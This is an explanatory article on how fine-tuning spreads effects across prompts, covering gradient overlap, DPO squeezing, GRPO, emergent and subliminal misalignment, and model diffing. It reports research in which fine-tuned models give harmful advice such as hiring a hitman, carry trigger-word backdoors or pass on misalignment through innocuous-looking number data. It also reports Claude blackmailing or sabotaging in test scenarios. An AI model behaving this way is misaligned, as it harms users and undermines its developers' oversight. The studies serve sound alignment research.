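K(o,u) is the only factor that involves both prompts. Its entry for "owl" on both is a sum over all the weights, where each weight contributes its effect on the owl logit for u times its effect on the owl logit for o. A weight that raises the logit by 3 per unit on u and by 2 per unit on o contributes 6. If it lowered the logit on o by 2 instead, it would contribute −6. A weight that affects the owl logit on only one prompt contributes nothing. K also has entries for pairs of different tokens, so training on "owl" can raise or lower the logit for "parrot"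 on another prompt. Researchers call K the empirical neural tangent kernel, and some methods for tracing an answer to its training data use similar sums of products.

The sum includes only the weights that training is allowed to adjust. Two developers who teach a model the same preference by adjusting different sets of weights may therefore get different side effects, even if their models give the same answers about favourite animals.

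For longer answers, the formula applies at each token, counting the earlier answer tokens as part of the prompt. The change at each token of the observed answer is the sum of contributions from every token of the training answer.

### An example with three animals

Suppose a model can answer only "cat", "dog" or "owl". It summarises each prompt as a vector of features and multiplies the vector by a matrix to get the logits. Training adjusts only the matrix. On both prompts, the logits start at 2 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for owl. The two feature vectors each have length 1, and their overlap is 0.5 (an angle of 60 degrees). K then multiplies each animal's logit change on the first prompt by this overlap to give its change on the second.

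One step with η = 1 trains the answer "owl" on the first prompt. G is 0.468 for cat, 0.468 for dog and −0.937 for owl. Subtracting G from the first prompt's logits gives 1.53, 1.53 and 0.94. On the second prompt, the logits change by half as much, to 1.77, 1.77 and 0.47.

| Answer | Both prompts before | Trained prompt after | Second prompt after |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 46.8% | 39.2% | 44.0% |
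| dog | 46.8% | 39.2% | 44.0% |
| owl | 6.3% | 21.6% | 12.0% |

The owl's share of answers to the second prompt nearly doubles, although the model never trained on that prompt. If the overlap had been zero, the answers to it wouldn't have changed, and with an overlap of −0.5, the owl's share would have fallen to 3.2%.

The formula overestimates these exact results because it treats the probabilities as fixed while the step is changing them. On the second prompt, the logits change by −0.234, −0.234 and 0.468. The average change, weighted by the original probabilities, is −0.190, so the formula gives a rise in the owl's log-probability of 0.468 + 0.190 = 0.658. The true rise is 0.640. On the first prompt, where the logits moved twice as far, the formula gives 1.316 and the true rise is 1.227. The error shrinks roughly with the square of the step size, so it is usually negligible at the much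 smaller learning rates used for fine-tuning.

### Which prompts overlap

Two questions that look unrelated to a person can still have a large K. Consider any single matrix in the network. At one position in the text, it receives a vector a, and the model's logits respond to changes in its output along some direction d. On another prompt, the matrix receives a′ and the corresponding direction is d′. Its contribution to K is

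(a · a′) × (d · d′)

and the total adds up such terms over all trained matrices and pairs of positions. A shared topic is one way to get similar vectors, but a shared format, language or tone could have the same effect.

Ren and Sutherland first demonstrated this on handwritten digits. Training a small network on a picture of a 4 made it more likely to read a 9 as a 4, while its answers for a 0 hardly changed. With language models, they found that training on any answer written by ChatGPT strongly affected the probabilities of other answers written by ChatGPT, whatever they meant. When the training text was ChatGPT's paraphrase of an answer, the probabilities of other ChatGPT texts rose more than that of the original answer. Shared phrasing is probably the reason, though the researchers didn't isolate its effect.

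In real models, the feature vectors just before the final matrix tend to point in similar directions. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) reports that the average cosine similarity between these vectors for different texts was 0.606 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.656 in Qwen2.5-3B, with sample minimums of 0.247 and 0.042. The example's overlap of 0.5 is therefore quite realistic for this part of the network. With an overlap of 0.606, the second prompt's owl share would have reached 13.7%.

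Tomihari split K into a part that comes from the final matrix and a part that comes from all the earlier weights. Whenever the feature vectors of the training prompt and another prompt have a positive overlap, the first part raises the trained token's log-probability on the other prompt more than any other token's, whatever that prompt is about. Tomihari derived this for reinforcement learning, but an SFT step has the same form. So training on "owl" slightly raises the word's probability after nearly any prompt, even "The capital of France is". The answer there stays the same, because doubling a probability of one in a billion still leaves "owl" very unlikely. The answer could change where an owl was already plausible, for example in a request for a bedtime story or a team mascot.

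This part of K disappears if the developer freezes the final matrix, as in some of the LoRA adapters described earlier. The preference can still spread through the other layers, but the overlap depends on how each prompt uses them. The trained token won't necessarily gain the most on every prompt.

### What rises and falls during SFT

Ren and Sutherland tested their account on six models from the Pythia and Qwen1.5 families, with 410 million to 2.8 billion weights. They fine-tuned on 5,000 examples at a time from two collections of human preferences, one published by Anthropic and the other called UltraFeedback. Every 25 updates, they measured the log-probabilities of different answers to 500 of the training questions, including answers from the training data, paraphrases, random sentences and scrambled words.

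During SFT, the average log-probability of the training answers rose from about −130 to −90. Paraphrases of these answers, answers that human raters had rejected, and random English sentences also became slightly more likely at first, then less likely. In the formula, G is large early in training, so any text that overlaps with the training answers becomes more likely along with them. As the model learns those answers, G shrinks and this effect weakens. Because all probabilities must sum to one, further gains for the training answers then make the other text less likely. Scrambled words, which overlap little with ordinary text, became less likely from the start.

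Training a model on the answer to one question can also make that answer more likely after a different question. The researchers measured the probability of question B's training answer as a response to question A. The model never saw this pair, but the probability kept rising throughout training. Answers from outside the training data followed the usual pattern of rising and then falling in probability, so the continued rise can't be explained by B's answer being ordinary, helpful English.

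Ren and Sutherland suggest that this causes some hallucinations, in which a model answers one question with facts or phrases that belong to another. Their measurements don't establish whether it does. A long answer with a log-probability of −130 has about one chance in 10⁵⁶ of being given, so its probability can rise enormously without the model ever giving it. A one-word answer such as "owl" needs a much smaller rise to appear in the model's output.

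### Pushing an answer down

SFT only pushes answers up, but DPO also pushes the rejected answer down. This reverses the sign of G for that answer and can have a strange effect on the others. The table shows a model with four possible answers after one step that pushes down either the least likely or the most likely answer. The learning rate and feature length are both 1, as before.

| Answer | Before | After pushing down "newt" | After pushing down "dog" |
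|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 70% | 79.4% | 58.2% |
| cat | 25% | 18.1% | 36.0% |
| owl | 4% | 2.3% | 4.7% |
| newt | 1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

A step that lowers the probability of "newt" takes only 0.8 percentage points from it but adds 9.4 points to "dog", mostly from "cat". The step lowers the newt logit by 0.99 and raises every other logit by that answer's current probability, so the dog logit rises by 0.70 and the owl logit by 0.04. Raising the logit of the most likely answer is an efficient way to make an unlikely answer even less likely, but it also lowers the probability of every other answer.

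Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. For a model like this one, with fixed features and a trainable final matrix, they proved that the rejected answer always becomes less likely and the most likely of the other answers always becomes more likely. The remaining answers tend to become less likely when the model already strongly favours one answer, and they fall further if the rejected answer was already improbable. When the rejected answer is the most likely one, as in the last column, its probability spreads to the others instead.

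In the DPO experiments, which used the same models and datasets, the chosen and rejected answers both became less likely. Paraphrases of the chosen answers fell more slowly than paraphrases of the rejected ones, as one would expect if overlap spreads both the upward push on chosen answers and the downward push on rejected ones to similar text. To find where the probability had gone, the researchers took the model's most likely token at each position in the chosen answers and added up the log-probabilities. The total rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs, or passes through the data. Together, these tokens don't necessarily form a sensible answer, and the trained models sometimes repeated the same phrase over and over.

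This also explains why DPO often works better with answers that the model wrote itself. These answers are usually fairly likely, so rejecting one is like lowering the probability of "dog". Answers from a fixed collection may be very unlikely under the model, like "newt".

If this explanation is right, making the rejected answers likelier before DPO should reduce the damage. Ren and Sutherland tried this on Qwen1.5-1.8B by including the rejected answers in SFT as well as the chosen ones. Before DPO, the resulting model won about 47% of comparisons with the ordinary one. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% when ChatGPT judged and 60% when Claude did. Other answers also lost probability more slowly, as predicted. However, the modified model had seen twice as many SFT examples, so the win rates alone don't show that reduced squeezing caused the improvement.

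The proof describes a push on a single answer, but DPO always pushes two. Ren (2025) points out in the doctoral thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* that the squeezing cancels if the two pushes are equally strong and both answers are single tokens after the same prompt. In the table's example, pushing "owl" up and "newt" down would raise the logit for "owl" by 1, lower the logit for "newt" by 1, and leave those for "cat" and "dog" unchanged. The share for "owl" would rise from 4% to 10.2%. A developer who uses DPO to teach one-word favourites should therefore see little squeezing on the training prompt itself.

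In longer answers, the pushes on later tokens cancel only partly, because the text before those tokens is no longer the same once two answers diverge. For example, one answer might start "I think" and the other "I don't believe". In a small simulation with a 16-token vocabulary, Ren found that training on random positive sequences alone made the predictions flatter, while adding equally strong negative sequences made them more concentrated. Each question's rejected answer can also slightly squeeze the answers to other questions. Ren argues that a chosen answer's probability falls because thousands of these small effects eventually outweigh the direct push on it.

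The effect isn't inevitable. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) adds an SFT term to the DPO loss and reports that this largely prevents the fall in the chosen answers' probability. It didn't test whether the probability would have fallen without the term, and it assumes without proof that the squeezing analysis applies to its long, structured answers. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process both images and text, attributes the effect to rejected answers that are too easy to distinguish from the chosen ones. These pairs already have a small loss, but they can still push strongly against the rejected answer.

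### Reinforcement learning

Ren and Sutherland limited their original analysis to training on given text. In reinforcement learning, the texts to be compared keep changing. Later work has extended the formula to GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes several answers to a question. Training then makes each answer more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below.

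The rejected answers come from the model itself, which should limit squeezing, but they often overlap with the correct ones. Ren gives the example of a model asked to count the odd prime numbers below 30. A wrong answer lists the primes correctly but leaves 29 out of the count of odd ones. Lowering the probability of the whole answer also lowers the probability of the correct list, which the right answers also contain.

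*On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "lazy likelihood displacement" for cases where training makes correct answers only slightly more likely, or even less likely. Ren's thesis describes a test on 40 maths questions with eight answers each. For most questions, a single, unusually large training step raised the likelihood of the correct answers more when it ignored the wrong answers.

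An approximation of K partly predicted which answers would worsen most. For two small Qwen models, the predicted ten worst questions included 50% and 60% of the actual ten worst, compared with 18% and 21% for a random ranking. The approximation therefore captures some of the interference between answers.

The benefit for training is less certain. Weakening the push on the most harmful tokens raised Qwen2.5-3B's average score on five maths tests from 33.9% to 36.3%, but a 12.5-point jump on one test more than accounts for the gain. Removing the wrong answers lowered another model's average score from 41.1% to 39.8%, so they seem worth keeping.

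*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) similarly finds that, for models that use search tools, wrong answers do the most harm when the model assigns them low probability or when they closely resemble correct ones. *Gradient Coupling* (2025) applies the squeezing proof to GRPO's mix of positive and negative updates, and argues that making one mistake less likely can make another more likely.

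Rewarding answers can also have side effects. Tomihari trained Pythia-2.8B with GRPO and measured the entropy of its first token, which is high when probability is spread over many tokens and low when it is concentrated on a few. The entropy fell throughout training, and the model's answers became more alike in content and style. Tomihari attributes this to the final-matrix part of K. The model mostly generates tokens that are already likely, and rewarding them raises their probability further, including in other contexts. But even without any overlap between prompts, rewarding likely answers would lower the entropy on the training prompts, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

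### When the formula can be trusted

The formula describes a single small step, but fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands. To predict the accumulated effect, Ren and Sutherland assume that the relative influence of one example on the others stays fairly stable. K may change, as long as the same examples keep overlapping most with a given training example.

This could be checked directly on handwritten digits. K changed a great deal in roughly the first 30 epochs, but its ranking of how strongly the digits influenced each other was mostly stable afterwards. Fine-tuning starts from a trained network, so it should resemble the later period.

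For language models, K was too large to compute. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, K has 2.5 billion entries for each pair of token positions, and each entry is a sum over all trained weights. The researchers instead calculated a lower bound on K's magnitude from the observed changes in log-probability. The bound was fairly stable during SFT and DPO, but K could have changed a lot while the bound stayed stable.

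The assumption is most doubtful when fine-tuning substantially changes a model's internal representations, as it did in the malicious model that Sturgeon and colleagues studied. This could alter which prompts overlap, so measuring K only at the start might miss some side effects. According to the thesis, the terms the formula leaves out can also matter over a long training run.

Side effects also depend on the training algorithm. Adam carries over part of the previous steps and rescales each weight's step. Because of the rescaling, each weight's contribution to the overlap needs its own scaling factor, and weights with small gradients can contribute more than the plain formula suggests. The basic reason for side effects is still that the prompts share weights.

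### Why a small update can have a large effect

A very small weight update can have large side effects, because its effect on the output also depends on the size of the activations that the weights multiply. In the three-animal example, the feature vectors had length 1. Suppose they were ten times as long and the learning rate were a hundred times smaller. The matrix's gradient is proportional to the length of the features, so it would be ten times larger, and the weight update would be a tenth of its original size. Computing the logits multiplies this update by features that are ten times as long, so the logits would change by the same amount as before, and the owl's probability would still rise from 6.3% to 21.6%.

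In general, for a given learning rate, the weight update grows with the length of the features, while the change in the logits grows with the square of that length. A small update therefore doesn't guarantee a small change in the answers.

In a more realistic case, the feature vector might have 4,096 numbers, each either 1 or −1. Training can then raise the owl logit by 0.94, as in the example, by changing each weight in the owl column by just 0.00023. Gradient descent increases the weights where the feature is 1 and decreases them where it is −1, so every change raises the logit. If an update of the same size had random signs, the effects would mostly cancel and typically move the logit by only about 0.015.

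The same update affects other prompts whose features have similar signs. If a second prompt matches the first on three-quarters of the 4,096 features, its overlap is 0.5 and its owl logit rises by half as much. A prompt that matches on only half of the features is unaffected.

Small changes also accumulate over the length of an answer. An average rise of 0.01 in log-probability per token is hard to detect at any one position, but it makes a 200-token answer about 7.4 times as likely. Sandha and colleagues' coding agent, described earlier, shows that tiny updates can matter in practice.

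A developer who wants to limit side effects can penalise changes in the model's output probabilities instead of changes in its weights. Tomihari's analysis of reinforcement learning includes such a penalty, which grows as the probabilities move away from their values before reinforcement learning. But the penalty covers only the training prompts. If those prompts are all about animals, it does little to stop answers to other questions from changing.

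## How far does training on one thing change answers about others?

K is too large to compute for a real language model, so researchers can't yet use the gradient-overlap formula to predict how far a particular change will spread. Instead, they test this by fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of example and then asking it about something else.

### Insecure code and harmful advice

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In each one, a user asks for code and the assistant's reply contains a security hole that it doesn't mention. One reply copies a file and lets everyone on the computer change the copy. After training, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks.

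Betley and colleagues then asked the fine-tuned model eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They had GPT-4o score each answer for harm and coherence, and discarded the incoherent ones. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers about 20% of the time, and the original model never did. In their published examples, it suggests that a bored user try expired medicines and that a user fed up with their husband hire a hitman. The researchers call this emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with the developers' intentions. The rate of harmful answers was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

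These rates apply only to the eight questions the researchers selected, several of which lend themselves to dramatic answers. The rate on everyday requests is probably much lower.

Three control experiments help narrow down the cause. Training on secure code did not produce similar misalignment. Neither did training the model to stop refusing harmful requests, so the effect is more than a general loss of safety training. The models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests. The third control used the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. This did not produce similar misalignment either, so Betley and colleagues suggest that the assistant's apparent intent matters more than the code itself.

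Another possible reason is that a request for insecure code already makes the model more likely to write it, so G in the formula is smaller and each training step changes the weights less. The control can't separate this effect from the effect of intent.

How much the answers change also depends heavily on the format of the question. Betley and colleagues had GPT-4o continue number sequences under an instruction to be evil, which produced many numbers such as 666 and 911. They then removed the instruction and fine-tuned new models on the 14,927 sequences. These models gave the most misaligned answers when the test question had the same structure as the training prompts. Fine-tuning on sequences from an ordinary GPT-4o had almost no effect. Asking the insecure-code models to put their answers into a Python template also raised the misalignment rate, even in models that had seemed unaffected,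 so a tester who asks only plain questions can miss a change.

A model can become misaligned without having had assistant training. When the researchers fine-tuned the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on insecure code, it answered every question with code, so they placed the questions inside a small web application for it to complete. In that setting, it gave misaligned answers more often than the assistant version did. However, insecure code and misaligned answers are hard to separate here because, for example, a script that makes a web page display "join my cult" counts as both.

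Training may cause broad misalignment only when most of the data is harmful. In one study that Betley and colleagues summarise, models trained on a mixture of secure and insecure code became broadly misaligned only when at least 75% of the examples were insecure. Further training on a small number of harmless examples, even from another field, removed much of the misalignment.

### Topics and tasks

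Prompts can be unrelated in topic or in the task they give the model. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment*, varied topic and task separately. They combined three topics (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarisation), and wrote 4,100 training prompts with harmful answers for each combination. They fine-tuned a separate model on each set with LoRA and tested it on all 12 combinations and on 240 prompts about a wider range of subjects. A Gemini model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

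In Qwen2.5-14B, misalignment spread easily between topics and less easily between tasks, except between advice and tutoring, perhaps because both involve telling the user what to do. A model trained to tutor badly in one subject also tutored badly in the others, but its critiques were less affected. The misalignment rate was usually highest on the task the model was trained on.

Some of the difference between tasks comes from the prompts. A question about a risky investment leaves room for a plausible but harmful answer, while a request to summarise a passage about mathematics leaves very little. Askin and colleagues had a language model rate how much room each prompt left, and the prompts with more room had higher misalignment rates. But this can't explain why the task with the highest rate changes with the training data.

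The researchers repeated the experiment in an artificial language, using a small model trained from scratch. Each task had two valid answers, such as the first or last item in a sequence. The model learned to give one kind of answer everywhere, and the researchers then retrained it to give the other kind on one task in one domain. The change carried over to the same task in other domains, but much less to other tasks, even in similar domains. It spread further for tasks the model had learned well, although this comparison included only six tasks.

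Misalignment was easier to reverse than to limit to the task that caused it. Fine-tuning a misaligned model on good answers from almost any of the 12 combinations brought its misalignment rate on the wider set of prompts close to zero, whichever task had caused the misalignment.

### Spread through harmless-looking data

A "student" model can also acquire a trait by training on text from a "teacher" model that has it, even when the text contains no visible sign of the trait. This is called subliminal learning. For example, a teacher with a preference for owls can pass it on through lists of numbers. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a misaligned GPT-4.1 passed on its misalignment through number sequences, even after the researchers removed every sequence containing any of 34 numbers with negative associations, such as 666.

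Askin and colleagues compared three ways for a student to learn from a misaligned teacher. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the student trained on the teacher's answers to harmless prompts, with harmful answers filtered out. In the second, the student learned to match the teacher's full probability distribution at each token of those answers. In the third, the student wrote its own answers, and the teacher supplied only the probability it assigned to each token the student chose. The table shows misalignment rates for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over four teachers. The original model's rate was 6.7%, and the teachers' average was 83.3%.

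| Training method | Varied requests, 1,200 samples per pass | Maths problems, 7,500 samples per pass |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the teacher's answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Student writes, teacher scores | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Student matches the full distribution | 71.5% | 31.8% |

(Another table in the paper gives 28.0% instead of 31.8%.) Training on requests that resembled the test questions spread more misalignment, but training on maths problems still roughly quadrupled the original rate. Misalignment also spread through text the teacher hadn't written, with a rate of 21.8% when the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities on the correct solutions supplied with the maths problems.

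The researchers tested whether the teacher or the text determines where misalignment appears. They had one misaligned model write the answers and another act as the teacher for the student, Qwen3-14B.

| Teacher misaligned on | Text from a model misaligned on | Medical tutoring | Sports summaries | Medical advice | Finance tutoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical tutoring | Medical tutoring | 65.2% | 25.8% | 74.8% | 45.2% |
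| Medical tutoring | Sports summaries | 61.5% | 26.5% | 76.0% | 42.8% |
| Sports summaries | Medical tutoring | 5.0% | 19.5% | 20.8% | 5.8% |
| Sports summaries | Sports summaries | 8.5% | 24.5% | 22.2% | 10.5% |

Changing the teacher altered the whole pattern of results, whereas changing the text had little effect. The table also shows the limits of the rule that task matters more than topic. The medical tutoring teacher made the student worse at medical advice than at finance tutoring, even though only finance tutoring shares the teacher's task, perhaps because advice leaves more room for harm.

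### Neutral conversations rated in four countries

The teachers in these experiments provided information about every token. Human raters usually provide much less, since they only score or choose between answers that a model has written. Researchers at Stanford tested whether a model could still pick up raters' opinions from this feedback. They used DPO to fine-tune four copies of the very small model Qwen2.5-0.5B on ratings from people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico. Each copy trained on about 600 pairs of answers from everyday conversations that avoided controversial subjects. In each pair, the chosen answer had scored at least two points higher than the rejected one.

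The researchers then compared each model's answers to international opinion surveys with those of people in the four countries. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, all four models scored about 0.74 for the United States and the United Kingdom and 0.70 to 0.72 for Chile and Mexico. The own-country advantage, which is a model's score for its raters' country minus its average score for the other three, was +0.022 for the US model, +0.021 for the UK model, −0.016 for the Mexican model and −0.033 for the Chilean one. Every confidence interval included zero, so they found no reliable sign that the raters' views had passed to the models.

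This measure mainly reflects how well the original model already matched each country, so it isn't well suited to the question. Suppose all four models were identical and scored 0.74 for the United States and the United Kingdom, 0.71 for Mexico and 0.70 for Chile. Their own-country advantages would be +0.023, +0.023, −0.017 and −0.030, almost the same as the reported values.

Comparing different models on the same country's answers avoids this problem. In one such comparison, the UK model matched Chilean opinion better than the Chilean model did, by 0.0024. The survey was large enough to make even this tiny difference statistically significant. But the researchers trained only one model per country, and the random order of the training examples could also produce a difference that small. Attributing a small difference to the raters would require training several models per country.

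The experiment also used only neutral conversations for training. If training on 600 pairs from openly political conversations didn't change this model's survey answers either, the null result would be weak evidence about neutral ones. The experiment is evidence against a large effect in a very small model. It could easily have missed a small effect, and larger models may be more susceptible, as they are to emergent misalignment.

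The US and UK models' writing styles differed slightly, if at all. Three of 22 features differed reliably, including the number of colons and question marks, but about one would do so by chance. A classifier did no better than guessing at telling the two models' texts apart. It was right 52.7% of the time, with a spread of almost ten points between test rounds.

### Training that stays narrow

Developers usually want good behaviour to carry over to situations outside training, but it often doesn't. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios where it works as an autonomous agent and could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. On average, it took the harmful action 22% of the time.

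Training the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaves well reduced the rate of misbehaviour on the original test only to 15%. The researchers then regenerated the answers with an extra instruction that made the assistant reason about its values, and removed the instruction before training. This reduced the rate to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much data reduced it to about 1%. However, training on these test-like scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour in a broader set of automated audits, so the original test alone would have made the problem look nearly solved.

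Another dataset, less similar to the test, consisted of ordinary chats in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. Training on 3 million tokens of it improved the test result as much as training on 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios had, and the resulting model also had the best overall score in the audits.

The advice may have worked because Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave, rather than because the advice differed from the test. Without the rewriting, the misalignment rate was 19%. Claude hadn't rewritten the test-like answers this way, so we don't know whether they would have generalised just as well if it had.

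In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although they had not written the stories to address blackmail. The improvement from such documents also persisted through later reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less encouraging result for a similar method. Training on documents about misaligned AIs made a model behave worse in situations close to those documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. In more realistic chat and agent tests, models trained on documents about aligned AIs scored similarly to those trained on documents about misaligned AIs. The two companies' results could differ because they used different documents or different models.

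In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general assessment, not a measurement, but it comes from a team at Anthropic that investigates unwanted behaviour in Claude.

Training aimed at a test can still have broader effects. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods against ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents hadn't optimised for, in longer simulated conversations, and in larger models. The agents worked on several benchmarks at once for each problem, which may have discouraged methods that worked on only one.

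### Overlap, personas and constant shifts

Researchers have offered at least three explanations for why training on one topic changes answers about others. The first is the gradient overlap in Ren and Sutherland's formula. The second, the persona explanation, is that the training examples make the model more likely to speak as a certain kind of character, which it then plays in other conversations too. The third, the constant-shift explanation, is that fine-tuning adds roughly the same vector to the model's activations whatever the text is about.

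| Explanation | Where answers should change most | What should limit the spread |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping gradients | On prompts that the model processes in a similar way to the training prompts | Changing weights that other prompts hardly use |
| Shared persona | Where the new character would answer differently from the old one | Giving the character an innocent reason for the same answers |
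| Constant shift | Wherever the model was already close to a different answer | Subtracting the added vector on every prompt |

These explanations can all be true of the same model. Gradients determine how training changes the weights, while a persona or a constant shift describes what the change does afterwards. The formula even predicts some constant shift. Write the vector that enters a matrix as m + r, where m is the average over all texts and r is the part specific to one text. The overlap between two texts is then

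(m + r) · (m + r′) = m · m + m · r′ + r · m + r · r′

Averaged over many pairs of texts, the last three terms come to zero, leaving m · m. By Tomihari's measurements, m · m is about 0.6 for the final feature vectors of Pythia-2.8B, if all the vectors have length 1. So a step that trains only the final matrix changes the logits on an average unrelated prompt about 60% as much as on the training prompt, and in the same direction.

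Narrow fine-tuning often shifts a model's activations in a consistent direction, even on unrelated web text. Adding more of this shift can make the model bring up its training topic in ordinary chats. But a constant shift can't be the whole explanation for how narrow training changes other answers. Betley and colleagues also trained models that became misaligned only when the user's message contained a trigger word, and a shift present in every conversation would have affected answers without the trigger too.

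Misalignment rates that differ across prompts are weaker evidence against a constant shift in logits, because the same increase barely changes the probability of an answer that starts out very unlikely. If the misaligned answer starts out very unlikely on most prompts, a uniform shift can look narrow.

The best evidence for the persona explanation is the control in which the user asked for insecure code for a class. The code was the same, but an assistant that helps to teach a class is a different character from one that sabotages its users. Betley and colleagues also summarise work that found a "toxic persona" feature in a model's activations. Training on insecure code strengthened this feature, which then became active on unrelated requests. Other studies they cite substantially reduced misalignment by suppressing similar directions in the activations. In experiments by Kutasov and colleagues,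 Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that some of its good behaviour is tied to the Claude character.

The two teachers' students had similar misalignment rates on sports summaries, between 19.5% and 26.5%, but on medical tutoring the rates were above 60% with one teacher and below 9% with the other. If fine-tuning only strengthened or weakened a single evil persona, the students should have had similar rates on medical tutoring too. The misalignment must depend on the task, or the two teachers must have passed on different characters.

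Overlapping gradients explain this dependence on task, and the effect of question format, more naturally. They can also explain the results in the artificial language, where neither kind of answer was good or evil and the model had no familiar villain to imitate. However, surface similarity is a poor predictor of overlap. The advice chats looked less like the blackmail test than the test-like scenarios did, yet they improved the result far more per token. The model may process advice about a dilemma in much the same way as a dilemma of its own, but confirming this would require measuring K.

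How far the effects of fine-tuning spread also depends on what the model learned before. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about different specifications (descriptions of how a model should behave), then gave them identical fine-tuning. The models could end up with different values. On the persona explanation, the documents change which character the model associates with the fine-tuning examples. But they also change the weights, and therefore the gradients, so this result is compatible with both explanations.

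Personas seem to best explain which behaviours appear together, while overlapping gradients seem to best explain which prompts they appear on. Training a simple preference could help separate the explanations, because it involves no safety training. A developer could fine-tune a model to name the owl as its favourite animal, then measure its logits on other prompts. If a constant shift is the main cause, the logit for "owl" should rise about as much in a weather report as in a question about pets. If overlapping gradients are the main cause, it should rise most after questions that resemble the training prompts. If the model has taken on a bookish persona, it should also become more likely to name tea as its favourite drink and the library as its favourite building, although neither word appeared in the training data.

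## Can comparing a model before and after training show what it learned?

Checking whether "owl" has become more likely in a weather report only helps someone who already suspects the training involved owls. Someone who has both versions of a model but knows nothing about the training needs a method that reveals the topic. Comparing the two versions in this way is called model diffing. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that a simple form of it often works. They subtract one model's activations from the other's on text unrelated to the training.

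### The average difference

The method runs the original and the fine-tuned model on the same text and compares their residual streams at the middle layer:

δ(x, j) = h(tuned; x, j) − h(original; x, j)

where x is the text and j is the position of a token in it. Minder and colleagues computed this for the first five tokens of 10,000 samples of ordinary text. They then averaged over the samples, which left one vector for each of the five positions.

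Averaging the differences between the two models over many texts separates changes that fine-tuning causes on every text from changes it causes only on particular texts. Suppose each difference is the sum of a shared vector and a part that varies from text to text and is ten times as long. If the varying parts are unrelated, averaging 10,000 of them makes them about 100 times shorter (the square root of 10,000), or about a tenth as long as the shared vector, which stays the same. The drawback is that averaging also makes a change that appears in only one text in a thousand a thousand times smaller.

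The average difference is a list of a few thousand numbers. One way to translate it into tokens is the logit lens, which treats it as the model's final activation and multiplies it by the model's final matrix. Minder and colleagues got better results with another technique, Patchscope. They give the fine-tuned model a prompt that repeats items in a pattern, such as "man → man" and "hello → hello", and ends in a question mark. At the question mark, they replace the model's activation with a multiple of the average difference, then read off the most likely next tokens. These tend to be words related to whatever the vector represents.

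The items in the prompt can affect the results, so the researchers use three versions of the prompt and keep only tokens that rank fairly high with all three. They also try 30 multiples of the vector, and a language model picks the one that gives the most coherent set of tokens.

The vector can also steer the model. Minder and colleagues add a multiple of it at every token while the fine-tuned model answers 20 ordinary requests. They use roughly the largest multiple at which at least eight of ten trial answers still make sense.

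### The model that loves cats

One of their test cases, taken from research on subliminal learning, was a version of Qwen2.5-7B that had developed a preference for cats after training on number sequences.

With Patchscope, "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" were among the ten most likely tokens. The most likely token was an arrow, at a probability of 0.953, but it only continues the prompt's own pattern. Steering made the preference much more obvious. When the researchers asked the steered model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it offered "a cozy cat coffee for the cat loving".

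An AI agent that saw these results concluded that the model had been "Finetuned for cat- and pet-centered content", and got the highest grade. Its conclusion correctly describes what the model learned but not the training data, which was all numbers. The average difference can therefore reveal a preference without revealing how the model acquired it.

This is also the only preference of its kind in the study. Minder and colleagues chose this model because it was the only public one they knew of that reliably showed the preference it had been trained to have. The result is therefore good evidence that the method can find a strong preference, but it can't show how often the method would find a weak one.

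### Can an agent work out the training goal?

The full test covered 33 fine-tuned models with between 1 and 32 billion weights. Twenty had each learned one of five false facts, such as bad cake-baking advice, from synthetic documents. Six had trained on harmful advice of the kind that causes emergent misalignment, six played a guessing game in which they hinted at a secret word, and one was the cat-loving model.

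Across these models, 20% to 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the training at the best of the five positions for each model. The language model that judged relevance was given the answer and the most frequent words in the training data, so it may have counted too many tokens as relevant. Two other judges agreed with it only moderately. But all three rated far more tokens relevant for the difference between the models than for either model's average activations.

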